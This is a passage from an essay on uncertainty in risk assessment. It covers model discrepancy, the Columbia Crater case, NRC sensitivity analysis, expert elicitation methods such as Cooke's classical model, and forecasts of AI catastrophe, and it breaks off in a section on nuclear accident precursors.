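The analyst tries a value of θ, runs the simulator and subtracts its output from the measurements. The remainders should be δ plus noise. The analyst doesn't know the shape of δ but assumes it is smooth, so that errors under similar conditions are similar. Analysts usually express this assumption as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. It assigns a likelihood to the remainders for each θ, and Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the analyst's prior beliefs about θ. The result is a corrected prediction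 with an error band that includes uncertainty about both θ and δ.

This can work very well within the range of the data. In the machine example, δ absorbs the missing losses. But δ can absorb almost any other error too, so an efficiency of 0.65 with one discrepancy curve fits the measurements exactly as well as 0.57 with another. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, suggests that the framework may be too flexible, since a bad simulator setting and a large discrepancy can compensate for each other. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), the fitted θ is guaranteed to approach its true physical value only if there is no discrepancy, or if the discrepancy averages zero and is unrelated to θ.

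Structural errors do the most harm to predictions outside the range of the data. Under the common assumption that δ averages zero, the correction shrinks towards zero far from the measurements, so the prediction there is just the simulator's output. At an effort of 20, the simulator predicts an output of about 11 with the wrong efficiency of 0.57, and 13 with the true efficiency of 0.65. The real output is 6.5, so the true efficiency gives the worse prediction when the simulator leaves out the losses.

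Most remedies add knowledge about where the simulator is reliable. *Physical Parameter Calibration* requires the discrepancy to average zero over part of the range. The estimate of the machine's efficiency is 0.57 when the analyst imposes this over all efforts from 0.2 to 4, and improves to 0.63 when the analyst imposes it only up to an effort of 1. The improvement comes from knowing that losses are small at low effort, which the measurements alone don't show.

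Li and Xiong extend this approach with a term for more complicated errors. They use it to predict how mirrors in chip-printing machines behave at temperatures far above those in the fitting data, and their predictions are much more accurate than those of earlier methods. Their method still needs an assumption about the average discrepancy, which they set to zero if nothing better is available. It also needs field measurements of the quantity the simulator predicts. Reactor engineers can get these for the spread of a fire or a radioactive plume, but can hardly get them for core damage frequency.

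### Crater and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula they had fitted to impact tests on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) reproduces one of their slides, which lists the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. Later analysis reduced the ratio to about 400.

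Crater predicted damage deep enough to go through the tile. The engineers discounted this prediction, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage from small projectiles. In effect, they took an adjustment factor learned from walnut-sized fragments and applied it to an object the size of a suitcase. They had no tests to show that the formula would still overestimate the damage at that scale.

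The foam had broken a panel on the wing's leading edge, which is made of carbon composite, not tile. Hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Measuring the foam more exactly would not have made Crater more suitable, because the formula did not describe impacts that large or the material that broke.

### Changing an assumption and recalculating

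Much of the NRC's practice involves checking whether the choice of model affects the decision, rather than determining which model is right. In the process Drouin and colleagues describe, the analyst lists the doubtful assumptions in a PRA, picks out those relevant to the decision, and recalculates the risk under credible alternatives. An assumption is "key" if an alternative could change the decision.

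Suppose a regulator's limit for the invented plant is one accident in 10,000 years. The plant passes if its safeguards are independent (one accident in 100,000 years) but fails if they share a battery (one in 9,250). Independence is therefore a key assumption, and someone should check the wiring. If the limit were one accident in 1,000 years, the plant would pass either way, and the regulator could decide without checking.

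For known omissions, the analyst can use a bounding calculation:

accident frequency ≤ modelled frequency + frequency of the omitted event × 1

An upper limit on accident risk can account for an event the model omits by assuming that the event always causes an accident. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year and the model omits a flood that happens at most once in 500,000 years, including the flood raises the limit to 1.2 in 100,000. The increase is so small that a detailed flood model would be a waste of effort. However, the new limit is only as reliable as the frequency assigned to the flood, which may itself come from a model.

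Analysts often change one assumption at a time, which can miss the effect of combined changes. If only one in twenty failures in the invented plant is shared, the interval is 17,000 years. If each safeguard fails twice as often as the analyst thought, it is 25,000 years. Either change alone keeps the interval above the 10,000-year limit, but together they reduce it to about 7,300 years.

The NRC also accepts what Drouin and colleagues call consensus models. Such a model has a published basis, and the relevant specialists have reviewed and widely adopted it. An analyst who uses one for an approved purpose need not consider alternatives. This avoids repeating the same arguments in every licence application, but agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than a test. Drouin and colleagues also point out that many consensus models are deliberately pessimistic, and overestimating the risk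 in one part of a PRA can hide an important risk elsewhere.

### Safeguards that are available on average

Some assumptions are so common that analysts may not think of testing an alternative. A plant's records show what fraction of the time its safeguards are out of service. A PRA typically multiplies this by the frequency of initiating events, which assumes that safeguards are as available when accidents begin as they are on average. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, dispute the assumption. Their correction amounts to an extra term:

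core damage frequency = average event rate × average unavailability + covariance

The covariance is positive if initiating events are more frequent when the safeguards are down. Suppose that the invented plant has an average of 0.1 disturbances a year, and that both safeguards are down together for 0.01% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives one accident in 100,000 years. Now suppose that storms occupy 1% of the time, and that during storms disturbances arrive at a rate of two a year and both safeguards are down for 0.5% of the time. Both figures are lower in calm weather, so the yearly averages stay the same. The accident frequency is now about ten times higher, at one in 9,600 years, and nearly all the risk comes from storms.

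Wortman and colleagues argue that the extra term can never be negative, so PRA estimates of core damage frequency are either too low or exactly right. They reason that an initiating event never repairs a broken safeguard, which is true but doesn't rule out a negative covariance. A plant that schedules maintenance outside the storm season, or shuts down when too many safeguards are out of service, has fewer disturbances when its protection is weak, so the simple product would be too high.

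They argue more convincingly that operating records can't determine the size of the term. Estimating it would require knowing how the chance of a disturbance changes from moment to moment, along with the state of the safeguards, and nobody observes that chance directly. They also note that a constant frequency may not exist if the climate is changing or if engineers keep finding and removing ways the system can fail.

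Analysts can handle particular cases by modeling the shared cause. For example, an event tree for storms can use the safeguards' reliability during storms. Wortman and colleagues cite the generators at Fukushima, and a flood model could have included their loss. The remaining covariance comes from connections the analyst has missed.

### Separate teams, one plant

If the structure of a model depends on choices like these, different analysts should get different answers for the same plant. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, tested this in a series of exercises. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four of them, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and whole accident sequences.

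In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams worked on the same set of problems about the system that supplies backup water to the steam generators at the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Their answers varied widely. Much of the variation came from how they turned the real system into a diagram: where they drew its boundary, which shared causes of failure they included, and how they read ambiguous failure records. A separate exercise on human error involved fifteen teams from eleven countries, including plant operators and licensing organisations, according to *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988).

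One such choice is enough to produce a large spread. If ten teams analysed the invented plant with identical test data, but some attributed 1% of failures to a shared cause and the others 20%, the first group would calculate an interval of 50,000 years and the second 4,800 years.

The chemical industry had a similar exercise, ASSURANCE, in which seven teams each analysed the same ammonia storage plant (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). According to *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, the plant had both refrigerated and pressurised tanks, and the organisers compared the analyses module by module to find where they diverged. Their frequencies for the same kind of release differed by orders of magnitude. The teams had taken failure rates from different sources and used different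 models of how the gas would spread.

A wide spread in different teams' estimates is clear evidence that a risk figure depends on who calculated it. Close agreement is harder to interpret, because ten teams that use the same consensus model may agree because they share its mistakes. If none of them thinks of a tsunami, the spread will not reflect the risk of one.

### Validating a model without data on its output

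Engineers at the University of Illinois have tried to use the uncertainty in a simulation to test its validity. *Probabilistic Validation Methodology for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2024) describes their method, which is for simulations that feed into a PRA but whose output can be checked against few or no measurements.

The method has 14 steps. Analysts first list everything that could make the simulation wrong, from its physical assumptions to its numerical approximations, and screen out inputs that hardly affect the result. They estimate the remaining uncertainties, separate randomness from lack of knowledge, and carry both through the simulation and into the PRA. The output is a band of possible probability curves. If the plant is safely within the regulator's risk limit even with this uncertainty, the analysts accept the simulation for that purpose. Otherwise,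 they rank the sources of uncertainty to see where new data would help most.

Bui and colleagues applied the calculation to a simulation of fires in a nuclear plant, connected to a hypothetical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The case study showed that the calculation is feasible and can identify which research would narrow the uncertainty band. It could not show whether the band contained the true risk of any plant.

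Like the NRC's sensitivity analysis, the method sensibly treats a rough simulation as good enough if the decision doesn't depend on its errors. But analysts can accept the simulation only if they have included all the important sources of uncertainty. If they applied the method to the invented plant using precise failure rates but leaving out the shared battery, the band would be narrow and the plant would pass.

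Estimating model-form uncertainty is the hardest step. Analysts can estimate the error from measurements of the output under the relevant conditions, if these exist. Otherwise, Bui and colleagues plan to estimate it from the causes of modelling error, but they list the technique for doing so as future work. The method is therefore least developed for cases without such measurements, which need it most.

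The same group is extending the method to AI systems in nuclear plants. Its test case is an automated fire watch, for which there are no performance data from real plants. The researchers define the system's trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that it will function as expected, and calculate how uncertainty about its output and operators' responses to it affects the plant's risk. In related work, *Uncertainty-Based Validation Methodology and Experimental Analysis for External Control Room Human Performance* (Albati, Sakurahara and colleagues, 2025) studies crews outside the control room by combining the method with experiments.

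### When the analysis itself may be wrong

An analysis may also contain a mistake that nobody suspects. Ord and colleagues argue that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the probability on condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a model gives one in a million, that there is a 1% chance the analysis is flawed, and that the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

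0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1.1/100,000

The total risk is eleven times the model's figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the model. If better engineering cut the model's estimate to one in a billion, the total would fall only to one in 100,000.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of a planetary disaster was below two in a billion per year. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the chance of at least one mistake would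 be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Five years after the collider began running, two researchers found a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived bombardment by cosmic rays, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. A corrected analysis put the upper limit on the risk even lower, at one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody could have known that before finding it.

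The 1% and the one in a thousand are guesses, so the table shows the total risk, in chances per million, for other guesses when the model's estimate is one in a million.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 101 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 101 | 10,001 |

The objection is right that the formula can't replace the model's figure with a better one, because the answers differ by a factor of 10,000. But someone who takes the figure of one in a million at face value is also guessing, because they assume that the product of the two unknown numbers is well below one in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 1%, the risk when the analysis is wrong would have to be well below one in 10,000, and that needs its own argument.

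Retraction rates are also an imperfect measure of how often errors undermine a risk estimate, because many errors in a paper would barely change the estimate. Anyone who counts those errors as flaws should use a lower risk for the case where the paper is flawed.

Sometimes there is evidence about how high the risk would be if the analysis were flawed. For American reactors, the record of one core damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years suggests what the risk might be if a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) were worthless. If a PRA estimates the risk at one in a million per reactor-year, a 1% chance that it is flawed raises the estimate to 3.6 in a million, and a 10% chance raises it to 27 in a million. There is no comparable record for a new kind of collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a disaster probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at CERN's collider, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain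 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses the flawed-analysis argument to explain why courts should give such a number little weight.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough probabilities for AI because a decision can't always wait for better ones, and doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The argument from Ord and colleagues is much weaker for probabilities that high. They note that if a model gives 10%, a small chance of error might change the estimate only to 10.001%. A flaw in such a high estimate could also easily mean that the true risk is lower.

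When an estimated probability is tiny, Ord and colleagues recommend a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total probability in the example falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. But analyses can share a cause of failure, just as safeguards can. If a tenth of the flaws come from a source both analyses rely on, such as a textbook theory or a data set, the total is about 2.1 in a million, and a third analysis that relies on the same source would barely reduce it.

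## Judgements from experts where data are missing

The 10% chance that the invented plant's safeguards share a battery and the 1% chance that an analysis is flawed were both guesses. Real risk assessments need many such estimates, because engineers don't destroy full-size reactors to collect failure data. They get these estimates through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining numerical judgements from specialists. A good procedure makes the judgements better informed and easier to inspect, but only a comparison with known answers can show whether they are right.

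### The panels of NUREG-1150

NUREG-1150 is the NRC's 1990 risk study of five American nuclear plants. Critics had complained that earlier risk studies used expert opinion without clear principles. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) set out the principles that the new study followed, which were to choose experts who are likely to disagree, train them in stating probabilities and avoiding common biases, and document everything.

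The analysts first picked unsettled questions that had a large effect on the risk. They recruited and trained a panel of experts for each group of questions. The experts studied the questions, often doing their own calculations, then met to explain their reasoning to each other. Afterwards, each expert gave a probability distribution in a separate interview, so that nobody had to defend a number in front of colleagues. The analysts averaged the distributions, weighting each expert equally, and put the result into the risk model.

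One panel dealt with events inside the reactor vessel. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* lists six issues that the panel considered. One was whether a main coolant pipe would overheat and break before molten fuel burned through the vessel. A broken pipe would release the pressure, so the fuel would be less likely to spray out violently. Another was whether heat would rupture the thin tubes in a steam generator, which would let radioactive gas bypass the containment building. For some other questions, the NRC's project staff acted as the panel, so the people building the model also supplied some of its inputs.

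This was a great improvement on unexplained guesses, since readers could now see what each expert had said and why. But the analysts did not test the experts on questions with known answers, so they had no measure of who judged best and gave the best and worst experts on a panel equal weight.

### Earthquakes and the informed community

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Both relied on experts, and their average results differed significantly. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the power industry's research body, the Electric Power Research Institute, then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should use experts. The committee published its procedure in 1997. The current version is the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*,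 from 2018.

The committee wanted a study to represent what the whole informed technical community would conclude, not just the participants. The NRC now describes the goal as capturing the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that specialists could defend, meaning the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and the distribution's upper and lower limits.

SSHAC studies come in four levels of effort. In a Level 3 study, a small team makes the judgements and other experts supply it with material. The team gathers data and models, and participants at a first workshop identify the most important issues. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models argue for them and answer the team's questions. The team then builds a logic tree, in which each branch is a defensible alternative with a weight, and calculates a preliminary hazard. At a third workshop, a panel of reviewers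 challenges the branches and weights. The panel follows the project from start to finish, and the study is complete only when the reviewers confirm in writing that the team considered the relevant evidence and justified its choices.

Suppose a team has three models of how often strong shaking hits a site.

| Frequency of strong shaking | Weight | Contribution to the mean, per million years |
|---|---|---|
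| 1 in 1,000 years | 0.2 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 years | 0.6 | 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 years | 0.2 | 2 |

The mean is 262 per million years, or one in about 3,800 years, and three-quarters of it comes from the most pessimistic model. If the team rejects this model as indefensible and rescales the other two weights, the mean falls to one in 12,900 years. The choice of models can therefore matter more than their precise weights. The NRC tells teams to leave out models they consider indefensible rather than give them a small weight just to look inclusive. It also warns that considering only published models may produce too narrow a range.

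Several of the rules are meant to counter known biases. People tend to overestimate what they know and to stay close to the first number they hear (anchoring). The NRC therefore suggests dividing early hazard results by a reference value, so the team can see which assumptions matter without learning how strong the calculated shaking is. It also recommends that teams not write up their preliminary models in detail, because people who have worked hard on a draft are reluctant to change it.

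All four levels have the same goal and require peer review. At Level 1, a few analysts work mostly from existing material, and at Level 2 they also consult outside experts. Cost rises most between Levels 2 and 3. Level 4 relies on individual experts and a facilitator instead of a single team, and the NRC considers it as reassuring as Level 3. After the Fukushima accident, American plant operators used Level 3 studies to reassess their earthquake hazards.

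The NRC acknowledges that "there is no quantitative test" of whether a study has captured the defensible range. Confidence in a study comes from following the process and from the reviewers' approval. Reviewers can check that the team considered every serious school of thought, but not whether any of those schools is right.

### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed in the late 1980s that analysts should measure how good experts are before combining their answers. In his method, known as the classical model, experts answer the questions of interest and roughly ten test questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

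For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

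Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch with

R = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

N is the number of test questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that fell in each interval. An empty interval adds zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts look it up in a table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

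Suppose an expert answers ten questions and four true values fall outside the 90% range, two at each end. The other six split evenly about the median. Then

R = 20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] ≈ 6.2

and the calibration score is about 0.10. The table gives the scores for other numbers of misses, again split evenly.

| True values outside the 90% range | R | Calibration score |
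|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

On ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain every true value scores lower than one whose ranges miss two, because 90% ranges should miss about one value in ten and a perfect record suggests that they are too wide. The score also penalises experts who consistently estimate too high or too low. If all ten true values fall inside the 90% ranges but above the medians, the expert scores only about 0.001.

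Calibration alone isn't enough, since an expert could do well with ranges too wide to be useful. The second score, information, is higher when an expert's distribution is more concentrated. The analyst takes a background range wide enough to include every expert's quantiles and the true value, plus a margin, and usually treats all values in it as equally likely. For one question, the score is

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

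where r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the background range that the four intervals take up. If the background runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 score 0.23, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The true value does not affect this comparison, so a confident expert scores well here even when wrong.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions. Cooke includes a cut-off so that experts can maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

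Calibration affects the product far more than information does. Suppose the expert with four misses has an information score of 1.5, and the expert with six misses has narrower ranges and scores 2.5. The first expert still gets about 97% of the weight. Two unlucky questions could take away nearly all of a good expert's influence, which is a serious drawback when there are only ten questions.

Experts in the SSHAC process are supposed to learn from each other during the study and revise their views. For his method, Cooke wants experts who don't need to learn from the elicitation, because the analyst will use their answers to questions for which there will be no feedback.

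### Averaging distributions, not ranges

Even when experts are weighted equally, the result depends on how their judgements are averaged. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the answer. Averaging the probability distributions keeps both possibilities and gives a range from about 0 to 11.

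As a test question, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

Across 49 studies, a simple average of the experts' medians typically had an error 46% larger than the median of an equally weighted combination of their probability distributions. Its error was 65% larger than that of a combination weighted by the experts' performance. Even someone who wants only a single best guess should therefore ask experts for their uncertainty.

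### Do performance weights work?

Cooke's weights should perform well on the questions used to set them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the weights beat equal weights on those questions in 32 of 33 studies. Comparing the two methods on the questions of interest would be a fairer test, but the answers to those questions rarely become known.

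The usual substitute is cross-validation. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the test questions, scored both methods on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. The overall score was calibration multiplied by information. Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights also scored higher in 42 of the later set of 49 studies, which had 530 experts and 580 test questions.

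The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. In the later set, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is small. But these scores can't reveal much overconfidence, because a study with ten test questions leaves only two for scoring, and a forecast that misses one of them still scores 0.19.

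Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights would work on new questions. He left out one test question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended this test and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference across 40.

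Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. The coin lands heads five times and tails five times, so the experts get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so performance weighting gives every omitted result a 32% chance instead of 50%. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

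This is a good objection to the leave-one-out test, but not a complete defence of the weights. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of the larger comparisons, which measure its performance by the same product of scores that it is built to maximise. But the data are public, and another group produced the cross-validation program. Cooke (2015) replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that Bolger and Rowe had not used the public performance data in their critical evaluation.

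Cooke and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require splitting the questions. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the shuffled panels should show differences as large as the real ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least on questions of the same kind.

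Most of the 530 experts were poorly calibrated, with about three-quarters scoring below 0.05. Performance weights helped most when a panel included at least one expert with a high calibration score, so the method can only identify good judges who are already on the panel.

In a risk assessment, I would not treat narrower ranges as an advantage in themselves. The mean of a risk estimate often depends on its pessimistic tail, as in the logic tree above. If an analyst gives the most pessimistic expert no weight because of two unlucky answers, the estimate could fall sharply. Reporting the result with both sets of weights would show whether the decision depends on the choice of weights.

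### Estimates that data later replaced

Early nuclear PRAs used expert estimates of how often initiating events would occur, which analysts later replaced with figures from operating records. Siu and colleagues note that the experts' estimates were higher than the later figures.

So if the experts erred, they erred on the side of caution. Their estimates may also have been right for early plants and look too high now only because plants have become better at avoiding disturbances. Siu and colleagues don't say how large the differences were, so we can't use the comparison to correct other estimates.

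The finding also concerns ordinary disturbances, which are the easiest events to estimate. Engineers knew of many when they made their estimates, and a fleet of reactors soon produced more. The finding is no reason to think that experts also overestimate the chance of rare events, such as two safeguards failing together from a cause nobody has seen.

### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

Most people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe do so directly, without breaking it into a chain of steps. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group of forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.001, while a concerned group put it at 0.25, 250 times as high.

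Averaging can't resolve a disagreement this large. The simple average is 12.6%, little more than half the concerned group's estimate. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.8%, a seventh of that. There is no record of past extinctions to show which method is better.

Even if both groups interpreted new evidence in the same way, they would not reach agreement quickly. Suppose an event occurs that both consider ten times more likely in a world heading for extinction than in one that isn't. The concerned group should raise its estimate of extinction risk from 25% to 77%, and the sceptics should raise theirs from 0.1% to 1%.

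Lohn argues that a single probability does not show how much of the disagreement comes from ignorance. For example, someone who has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, could assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones and put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But only one face in six is known to have a star, and as many as four in six could have one, since three are unseen. Lohn calls the known share belief and the possible share plausibility, and recommends asking experts for both.

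Two experts could both give an extinction probability of 0.25 for different reasons. One has strong evidence on both sides, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe. The other has almost no evidence, with a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997, and gets 0.25 because a quarter of that little evidence points to catastrophe. A policymaker should want to know which expert gave the estimate, because the second might change their mind after one good experiment. Belief and plausibility would help explain why experts disagree, but they are subjective too, and nobody can yet check them against outcomes to see who is right.

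The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a broader survey from May and June 2026, the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, in which Philip Tetlock's team selected the best forecasters from more than 3,000 participants. Colson and Cooke note that selecting about 2% of participants in effect gives the rest no weight, so the selection resembles a crude form of Cooke's method.

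In LEAP, experts gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. A second question was about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts' median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves up to 2030.

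| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. Under the rapid scenario, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

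Experts and superforecasters roughly agree about the smaller disaster, but they may share the same mistakes, like engineering teams that use the same consensus model.

### From short-run accuracy to catastrophes

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts of AI progress covering 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

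Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, had expected the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, to reach 32% by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

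These results have some bearing on catastrophe forecasts, because the LEAP experts think rapid progress is more dangerous. A forecaster who accepts their figures for 2100 and considers only the two scenarios can calculate the overall risk. With a 20% chance of rapid progress, it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. With an 80% chance, it is 8.4%. Someone who has consistently underestimated the pace of AI progress should probably move towards the higher figure.

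But the track record tests only how well forecasters predict the pace of AI progress. The 10% and 2% estimates are judgements about what people would do with very capable AI, how it would behave, and whether anyone could stop a disaster in time. Predicting a mathematics score requires none of these judgements. A forecaster could underestimate how fast AI will improve and still overestimate the harm, for instance by giving too little weight to how much the same abilities would help defenders.

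The outcomes of the short-run questions are also correlated. Revenue and test scores both rise when progress is fast, so a forecaster who is wrong about the pace will miss many questions at once. A forecaster who always predicts fast progress will do well in a fast period, even without special insight. Cooke's calibration score assumes independent questions, but twenty questions about AI progress may contain little more information than two or three. Weights based on Todd's results would also favour company leaders, who have a financial interest in predicting rapid progress.

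Small probabilities are hard to check. Suppose a sceptic often gives events a probability of one in a thousand, and we want to rule out that such events really happen one time in a hundred. By the rule of three, we would need about 300 independent questions on which the sceptic gave that answer and the event didn't happen. Eighteen months of questions about revenue and benchmarks won't provide that many.

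Even in engineering, the evidence for performance weights comes from test questions, not from the rare events that analysts care about. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that results on test questions might not extend to the questions of interest if the differences between experts came from the test itself. Their shuffling experiment makes luck an unlikely explanation for those differences, but it can't show that experts who judge last year's measurements well will also judge unprecedented disasters well. AI scenario models that take their probabilities from expert panels, or from language models standing in for experts, have the same problem.

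Questions about actual harm would make better tests. The LEAP survey includes a question about losses from cybercrime, which the FBI put at nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert expects $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is closer to catastrophe, and the median answers imply roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031.

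Suppose the concerned group had put that chance at 30% and the sceptics at 5%. If the event happens, an observer who initially trusted both groups equally should trust the concerned group six times as much as the sceptics, which would raise the observer's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 12.6% to 21%. If 2031 passes without such an event, the estimate would fall only to 11%. Even these modest changes are justified only if people who are good at forecasting disasters with fifty deaths are also good at forecasting extinction.

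## Near misses as evidence, in reactors and in AI

Catastrophes are too rare to check forecasts against, but near misses are more common. A near miss, or precursor, is a real event that would have become an accident if further safeguards had failed. Since 1979 the NRC has searched the operating records of American reactors for precursors and calculated how close each one came to damaging the fuel.

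The idea came from the committee that reviewed the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. In 1978 the committee recommended applying the study's methods to real events as they occurred. Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### Scoring a real event

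The analyst starts with the plant's risk model and sets the equipment that failed to "failed". Everything else keeps its usual failure rate, even if it worked during the event. The analyst then uses the model to calculate the probability that core damage would have followed, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability.

In *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, Lochbaum (2016) gives a simplified example with deliberately inflated numbers. A reactor loses its normal water supply, and five other systems could replace it. The fuel is damaged only if all five fail.

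| State of the plant | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| All five systems available | 0.95 × 0.26 × 0.12 × 0.32 × 0.28 | 0.27% |
| Third system out of service | 0.95 × 0.26 × 1 × 0.32 × 0.28 | 2.2% |
| Second system weakened | 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.12 × 0.32 × 0.28 | 0.36% |

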